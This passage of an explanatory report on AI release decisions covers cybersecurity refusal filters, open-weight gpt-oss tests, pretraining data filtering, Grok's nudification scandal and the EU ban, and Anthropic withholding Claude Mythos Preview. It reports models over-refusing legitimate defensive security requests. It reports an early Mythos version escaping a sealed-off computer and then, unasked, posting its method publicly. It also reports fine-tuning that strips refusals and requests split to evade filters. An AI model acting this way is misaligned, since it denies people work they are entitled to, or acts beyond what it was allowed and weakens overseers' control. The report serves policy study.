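A filter for chemical weapons can use Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a published list of substances that almost nobody using a general-purpose model has a legitimate reason to make. Cybersecurity has no equivalent list, because defenders use attackers' techniques every day. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) judge in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a request to scan a program for flaws contributes more to an attack if it also asks for working exploits,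 but professional testers need working exploits too.

What separates a tester from a criminal is permission, which the text of a request cannot prove. Linder and colleagues found three leading models that refused a request to collect password files from cloud storage and erase the access logs, then complied with the identical request after a different introduction. They propose that filters ignore the stated purpose and weigh five properties of the technical content:

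- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much skill the answer supplies
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

Models that do react to a user's stated purpose can become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending live systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% overall, including 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. Removing the mention from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%. These rates are out of date for current models, but there is still some reason to distrust a claim of authorisation,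 because attackers make it too.

Leaks also do more damage in cybersecurity than in weapons development. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of an imperfect filter with a weapons process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A novice with an unguarded model completes each step 95% of the time, and the whole process about 8% of the time. With the filter, an attacker as good as the best tester gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, where the success rate is 50%. The average success rate per step is then 77%, and the chance of finishing falls to about two in a million.

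This result depends on the attacker having one try at each step. With a second try and a fresh answer from the model, the chance of finishing is about 7% with the filter and 88% without it, so the filter's advantage shrinks to about thirteenfold. Retrying is hard for a novice in a laboratory, who may not know which step failed, but someone attacking a computer can usually run the code, see at once whether it works, and ask again. Attackers can also split the work into requests that each contribute little. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an attack campaign Anthropic documented in 2025, as a case where such requests added up to a serious attack, and they conclude that judging requests one at a time is not enough.

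Classifying requests by content makes a filter more consistent, but the filter then treats everyone who sends the same text alike. If a hired security tester and a criminal send the same request for an exploit, the developer must either give it to both or refuse both. To tell them apart, the developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is and whether they are allowed to attack the system in question. Vetted access is meant to collect this information.

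## Open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed

A classifier or an identity check works only while the developer runs the model. People who download an open-weight model can leave out such safeguards and train it further until it stops refusing. OpenAI tried this training on its own open model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that one further stage of training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and largely preserved the model's other abilities. Against anyone willing to do this, the share of harm that safeguards prevent (s in the earlier model) is close to zero. The developer's choice is then little more than whether to release the model.

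The developer also can't recall the weights, because people can keep using and sharing their copies even after a hosting site takes the files down. Suppose again, as in the GPT-2 example, that the benefit is 100, that the harm is equally likely to be 20 or 300, and that there are no safeguards. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers, notices the harm a tenth of the way through the period and shuts off access has a net loss of 20 in the bad case and an average of +30. A developer that has published the weights has a net loss of the full 200, so its average is −60, as before. An open release therefore needs better evidence beforehand than a release through an interface.

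Most of the benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone. Scientists can examine the model's internals and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire their closed models. Users can also decide for themselves what the model should refuse.

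### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release indefinitely for more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). OpenAI published two versions on 5 August. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, fits on one high-end graphics chip, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

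OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could train the larger model up to OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI's closed model o3 was a useful yardstick because the company had judged it to be below that level, and had recently begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

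Wallace and colleagues then played the attacker. They assumed someone with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own best methods, they removed the refusals. They then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity. They compared the biology copy with human experts and with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking:

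| Biology test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | about 20% | Above | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Below | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Clearly above all three |

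The biology copy beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and scored lower on the other three tests. SecureBio ran four more tests and found the copy about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with a browser.

The cybersecurity copy was trained on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, then tested on professional-level ones. It scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, within the margin of error, and still below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon, and training on hacking puzzles did little to fix them. This finding is now the most out of date, because later models have improved most at long tasks of this kind.

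OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and the company released it. The design was an advance because developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused, and an outsider could learn little from that about what a determined attacker could make of the model. The comparison with rivals was also stricter on gpt-oss than it needed to be, since Wallace and colleagues gave the other open models no extra training.

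In other ways the tests may have understated the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used little training data and basic tools. Tests before release also cannot account for better training methods that people invent later, when the weights will still be available.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Some of those 11 improved the tests, for example by replacing a version of the protocol test that had overstated scores.

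METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine of them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what would happen if an organisation with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up, heavily retrained the model and published the retrained version.

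METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI has not published the scores that would make a model High. When METR pressed the point, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the trained gpt-oss scored mostly below o3, but not how far below High it was.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the state of the art, and the answer changed during the assessment. SecureBio had found gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model at the time. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The case for release was now stronger, although gpt-oss was no safer. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the decision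 on this ground, calling the standard a moving target that OpenAI applied without outside oversight. The article adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

OpenAI's comparison with existing open models is an application of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned into a framework for judging open releases. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

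1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Collect evidence of how much open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. This helps explain why researchers had disagreed so sharply, since they were often addressing different steps, but it doesn't make the studies wrong. The framework also helps distinguish risks that people tend to lump together. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, but low for automated searches for software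 flaws.

The second judgement rested on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers, and in 2026 that assumption is no longer safe. Hugging Face's staff had to turn to an open model after commercial ones refused to analyse the attack on the company. The security company Hacktron tested eight models, some open and some closed, on finding flaws that a web application's developers had since fixed. Its report, *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini), found that the open models trailed the best closed ones only narrowly. It also objects that some closed models perform worse on security work without telling the user. This was a company's own test on one small application, but its result is consistent with the Hugging Face case. Open models now matter more to both attackers and defenders than they did in 2024.

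Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the framework is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

Its weakest point is the boiling-frog problem, in which small increases in risk add up to an intolerable total. Suppose society can tolerate 100 units of expected harm a year from open models, existing ones cause 20, and each developer releases a model if it adds no more than 10% to the current total. If every release adds the full 10%, the first adds 2 units, and hardly anyone would object. The seventeenth adds only about 9 units and passes the same test, but it takes the total past 100.

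Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and recommend that developers of open models consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Marginal risk depends on the baseline. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, companies' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous model already available. Against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, the seventeenth developer in the example would measure a fivefold rise in risk instead of a 10% rise.

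Some companies go further and allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* objects that a company can rarely measure a competitor's model well enough to make this comparison. It adds that some harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users even if an equally risky product is already on sale.

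Still, marginal risk is the right measure of what a single release changes. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, a would-be attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2 instead, so the world would have been only slightly safer. But marginal risk alone can't determine whether the total risk is acceptable. That also requires a fixed limit, which OpenAI had in its High threshold. METR's complaint that the threshold was undisclosed is serious because the threshold was the part of the decision that guarded against small increases in risk adding up across releases.

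### Removing the knowledge before training

If users can remove any safeguard added at the end of training, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology. A list of keywords flagged about one document in twelve. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document. A milder one, for the final phase of training, used a classifier to review the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

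O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public set of questions about dual-use biology that stands in for truly dangerous knowledge. When the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred.

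How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. The retraining run took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power. Others spent more than $200,000 producing the stand-in dataset and its questions, and a dangerous equivalent would probably be harder to assemble. That would slow a lone attacker but probably not a state.

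The filtered model showed no loss of ability on tests of knowledge and common sense outside biology, though removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The greater harm is to legitimate specialists, because a vaccine researcher who downloads the model finds the same knowledge missing as everyone else does.

Filtering also fails in several situations:

- **When the user supplies the information.** Given a passage containing the answer, or in principle a search tool that finds one, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage gains little from the model. This seems less reassuring for a strong model that can combine many papers and plan work from them.
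- **When an attacker combines methods.** Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and it stopped the models from using supplied passages. No defence held when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the model and gave it the passage.
- **When the problem is behaviour.** Filtering toxic text doesn't reliably produce a model that resists writing it, probably because insulting someone takes no specialised knowledge.

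The method would probably also work less well for cybersecurity. A developer cannot remove programming skill from a general-purpose model without ruining it, and general weaknesses held gpt-oss back in hacking.

Weak filtering of training data may achieve almost nothing. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model's biology scores were still in line with those of o4-mini, a closed model trained without the same cut. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, since it may mean that an attacker would gain little by training the model on the removed text. The result is also a reason not to count a partial filter as a safeguard.

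Later work has strengthened data filtering, though mostly on small models and with medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced the unwanted ability just as much and did less harm to other abilities. The effect grew with model size, and in their largest models it slowed learning of the removed subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and suppressed the subject during the main training. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

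These methods depend on finding the dangerous text, and labelling it accurately in a huge dataset is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a marked group of parameters during training and deletes those parameters afterwards. In earlier work that it cites, this approach still worked when researchers had identified only half of the harmful samples. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that the approach also produces two models from one training run, so a developer could publish the version without the dangerous knowledge and give the complete one to vetted users. This would give specialists back some of what they lose through filtering.

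The evidence is less encouraging for models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Experiments in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) suggest that attackers may be able to recover abilities that developers tried to filter out. Other proposals, such as encrypting the weights so that the model runs only on approved hardware, have not been tested on the largest models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

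### Open models in late 2026 and the case for withholding closed ones

Open models are now a few months behind closed ones. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how long before each open model's release a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The lag has mostly been two to six months, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on Raschka's index, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

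Fewer people can use the best open models than these figures suggest. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a September report by Mozilla, notes that the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A state or a well-funded criminal group can still run the largest models, and others can pay a hosting company to do so. The host can then see their requests, which restores some of the monitoring that open release removes.

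Some people argue that open-weight models weaken the case for withholding closed ones, because a determined attacker need only wait. If an open model with the same ability and removable safeguards appears within months, withholding the closed model delays the attacker only briefly, while its legitimate users go without it. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that the White House suggested in July that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Within a week, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that vague legal standards already favour closed developers, who can comply more easily because they can monitor their models, and that governments should restrict open models only on confident evidence.

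Others reply that even a few months' delay is worthwhile, and that the danger of open models is a reason to restrict them too. Anthropic has long argued that open models lack adequate safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, basing each model's degree of openness on a rigorous assessment of its risks. No such standard is in common use.

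The lag reduces what withholding can achieve, but it doesn't by itself make release the better choice. In the earlier case, the model had a benefit of 100 and an added harm of 300 over a year. If an equally capable open model arrives after four months and replaces it for everyone, releasing the closed model without safeguards matters only for those four months, and the net loss from release shrinks from 200 to about 67. Withholding is still better until the open model arrives, particularly if the developer gives defenders a head start. After that, withholding prevents almost no harm.

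The lag between closed and open models may also depend on what closed developers do. The White House has accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If distillation accounts for much of the open models' progress, withholding a model also keeps imitators from training on its answers, and the open equivalent may take longer than four months to appear. If distillation accounts for little, withholding the model will make little difference to the wait.

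## Grok's image editing and the European ban on nudification tools

On 2 December 2026, a ban on AI systems that undress people in pictures without their consent began to apply across the European Union. The ban also targets child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers added the ban after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. At the turn of 2026, Grok let users of the social network X undress strangers in photographs without their consent.

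Most of the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 and gpt-oss were forecasts, but Grok's image editing harmed identifiable people. Some of them found the altered pictures under their own posts, and outsiders could count the pictures within days. Undressing people in pictures is also a narrow ability, so a developer could block it and leave nearly all of an image editor's other abilities in place.

### What users did with Grok

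xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot (2026). Just before Christmas it added an "edit image" button that worked on any picture on X, as Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports from the news agency AFP. Users could also reply to somebody's post, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and the account would publish the result in the thread. Interest exploded on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before.

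Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives the estimate by AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris. Conger and colleagues made another for the *New York Times* and also reported one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit.

| Count | Images examined | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
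| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | About 65% sexualised men, women or children, or 3 million of 4.6 million |

All three used AI models to sort the images. The Center's figure is the highest partly because it includes men and children as well as women, and because its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending. The newspaper's more cautious count is still well over a million.

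None of these figures measures how many real people had their images altered without consent, because they are based on what each picture showed, not on whether the person in it had agreed. There is indirect evidence that consent was rare. Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of the replies that tagged Grok, the person asking was not the author of the original post, though that figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so most of those depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

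The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls the images child sexual abuse material and treats 23,000 as a minimum, but the Center's figure was a central estimate and did not use the legal definition.

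Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, but the scale of Grok's output is evidence against any argument that one more added little risk. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's output in nine days was about forty times as large even on the newspaper's count, though videos and still images aren't directly comparable. Grok also made the edit easy and published the result where the victim's followers would see it.

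### What xAI changed

In early January, Grok's account posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was under way, as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer knew or planned. The changes that followed came in steps:

- **8 January:** X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The edit button and the separate Grok app and website stayed open to others.
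- **14 January:** X announced that it had stopped the account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying users, according to DW. It also began blocking such images in places where they are illegal.
- **By 19 March:** xAI had limited image generation in the app and on the website to subscribers.

The first step greatly reduced the number of images, but a subscription fee does not show that the person in the photograph has agreed. The second step was a real safeguard, but it had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still made sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation had found that people used the app to make sexual images of children, according to Indicator. In June, *Wired* reported that Grok was still hosting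 sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Vergnolle also lists accusations that xAI never built guardrails that are standard in the industry. If these accusations are true, xAI could have prevented much of the harm with existing methods and did not have to choose between a crude filter and withholding the tool.

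### How governments responded

| Government | Action in 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok, 10 January | Lifted the block on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok, 11 January | Lifted the block on 23 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok, 16 January | Lifted the block on 21 January |
| Britain | Media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, 12 January | Ofcom began deciding in October whether X had broken the law |
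| California | Attorney general opened an investigation, 14 January | No outcome known |
| European Union | Commission announced an investigation, 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |
| France | Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices, 3 February | Musk ignored a summons for 20 April; the investigation went on |
| Ireland | Data protection regulator opened an inquiry, February | No outcome known; police had 244 separate investigations by 3 March |
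| Canada | Privacy commissioner investigated | Found on 11 June that Grok had broken privacy law |

The Asian blocks took the whole chatbot away from everyone in each country, but they lasted only 5 to 22 days and ended with concessions. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. X announced its bikini rule four days after Indonesia's block, but other governments were also pressing it by then, so it's hard to say which pressure worked.

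The investigations have been much slower. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports that X had introduced new restrictions on Grok by October, and cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok sexualised people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Several victims sued in the meantime, including three teenagers from Tennessee and the British MP Jess Asato.

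The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely tied to it. She adds that if the law isn't enforced here, there is little hope it will be enforced where the content is less clearly illegal.

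### What the European ban covers

Before the ban, no single EU law prohibited nudification tools, and regulators treated their output as a problem of content, privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). On 19 November 2025, before the scandal peaked, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act. Parliament and the member states added the ban to the package, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). The ban is separate from the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models.

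The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions. One covers systems that generate or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable natural person’s intimate parts", or that show such a person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent. Authorities may still generate such material for criminal investigations, and testers may generate it to check whether a system complies.

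A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. The provider also breaks the law if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

The second case applies to general-purpose tools. If ordinary users can repeatedly get a photo editor to undress people, and its provider has no adequate safeguards, the editor is illegal even if the company built it for editing holiday photos. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss read the text the same way. The provider can make the tool legal by adding safeguards, so the ban is in effect a condition of release.

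The standard the safeguards must meet is less clear. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the outcome, while the explanatory text before the articles accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The safeguards must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Because no filter stops every attempt, a regulator could fail almost any provider under the article's wording but pass many under the explanatory text. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

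Open-weight models pose a harder problem, because users can remove their safeguards. While the law was under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a civil-society group, argued that providers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly addresses this concern. It excludes outcomes that require significant technical modification, and a provider's corrections are judged in light of how it released the system. But neither the article nor its explanation defines how much retraining counts as significant, which will largely determine whether the publisher of an open image model is responsible for what others do with it.

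The ban also covers only some of the kinds of images that caused the scandal. It leaves out partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so it doesn't cover most realistic pictures of an adult in a bikini. X's own rule of 14 January forbids these pictures, and the counts of sexualised images included them. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how many of the 1.8 million or 3 million images the ban would have covered. Canada's parliament debated the same boundary. In spring 2026 its members amended a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" images but voted down a proposal to add other sexualised or humiliating contexts.

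National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, depending on which limit applies to the company. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. For a chatbot built into a very large platform, the Commission first looks to the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. This will be of little help if the assessment omits the chatbot, as X's did.

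Critics quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) expect problems because victims must prove that a picture identifies them. The researcher Silvia Semenzin argues that whoever makes or shares the picture should have to prove consent. The law does this only in part, by requiring any system intended for intimate images to have a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

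### What a strict filter costs

Several legitimate edits resemble the harmful ones. A shop may want customers to see themselves in its swimwear, a surgeon may want to simulate the result of breast surgery, an artist may work with nudes, and a satirist may want a president in a bikini. The ban allows most of this, exempting clothing try-ons that expose nothing intimate, medical images made with consent (or without it in an emergency), cartoons, and nudes that depict no identifiable person. A strict filter blocks more legitimate edits than the ban does. X's rule blocks the swimwear customer and the satirist along with the abuser, because the software can't determine from a photograph and a request whether the person shown has agreed. Cybersecurity filters have the same difficulty determining whether a user has permission to attack a network.

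The loss of legitimate uses is probably small, though none of the groups that counted Grok's images measured what the January rule blocked. Satire of well-known people can't account for much of it, since only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures, many of them presumably in ordinary clothes. Shops and hospitals can use specialised tools that record consent, a form of vetted access in which the check covers the person depicted as well as the user.

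The balance also depends on how often the people pictured have consented. Suppose each consensual edit of this kind does 1 unit of good, each non-consensual edit does 20 units of harm, and a share c of requests have consent. Blocking them all is better whenever 20(1 − c) is greater than c, which holds until consent reaches about 95%. If each non-consensual edit does only 5 units of harm, the break-even point is about 83%. In biology, by contrast, nearly all requests are innocent.

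Few of the objections rested on usefulness. Finland, in comments published by the Council of the EU, opposed new prohibitions because they would delay the package and make the rules less predictable, and AlgorithmWatch worried about open-source developers. Neither argued that people need a general-purpose tool that undresses others. Musk objected on free-expression grounds. In January, when the British prime minister raised the possibility of banning X, Musk replied that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship".

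That argument has some force against banning X or blocking Grok, since either would silence a great deal of lawful speech to stop one kind of picture. It has much less force against a filter on realistic nudity, which leaves satirists free to draw a politician naked or write whatever they like. The EU's lawmakers accepted that the ban interferes with free expression, so they limited it to realistic depictions of identifiable people. As a result, it does not cover some political abuse. Fake pictures of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie went viral in 2026, and Meloni said that opponents had passed them off as real. If such a picture reveals no intimate parts, the ban does not apply to the tool that made it.

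## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld for lack of adequate safeguards

The dangerous ability of Claude Mythos Preview was part of a general skill, programming, unlike Grok's ability to undress people in photographs. The model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could find security flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, and Anthropic decided not to put it on general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and unsupervised work, which also made the model better at repairing software.

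### What the tests found

Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are separate skills. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found many flaws but could rarely exploit them. Mythos Preview did both, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this as a primary reason for the limited release.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
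|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in real software (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits from known Firefox crashes | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Full takeover of a program, in about 7,000 runs on open-source code | 0 | 10 |

The Firefox result is narrower than it looks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, every attempt started from a crash that Opus 4.6 had already found, and the test left out the browser's outer layers of protection. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, though Mythos Preview could exploit others when Anthropic removed those two.

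Outside testers ran an early version against simulated networks. It completed an attack on a corporate network that they thought would take an expert more than 10 hours, and no other model had completed that attack. The network had no active defenders, and the model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems. By late May, however, it had completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks.

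The model also lowered the skill and money an attacker would need. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. The runs uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

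### The decision and the reason for it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the company to withhold the model, according to a footnote in the system card. Under the policy, the card assesses the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model itself, and AI that speeds up research, and it concludes that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic therefore withheld the model because of a danger that the policy's thresholds did not cover.

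Withholding a model from the public does not reduce the risk from the model's own behaviour when its developer's staff use it. Anthropic's staff had used early versions of Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure public websites. Anthropic judged the risk from the model's own behaviour to be very low but higher than for earlier models.

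Anthropic offered the model outside the company through Project Glasswing, which limited participants to security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people.

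The same announcement explains why everyone else had to wait. A general release needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Anthropic knew of no developer that had them. The system card sorts risky requests into three groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing a computer worm, which almost never has a harmless purpose.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which has some harmless purposes but could do significant harm.
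- **Dual use**, such as looking for flaws, which is usually harmless.

Because Anthropic had vetted its partners, it monitored all three groups among them but blocked none. In a general release, it planned to block the first group and, in many or most cases, the second. That would stop professional testers as well as criminals because, as the experiments on cybersecurity filters showed, the two can't be distinguished by the text of their requests. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. When it generally released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, it blocked whole subjects.

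### More flaws than people could fix

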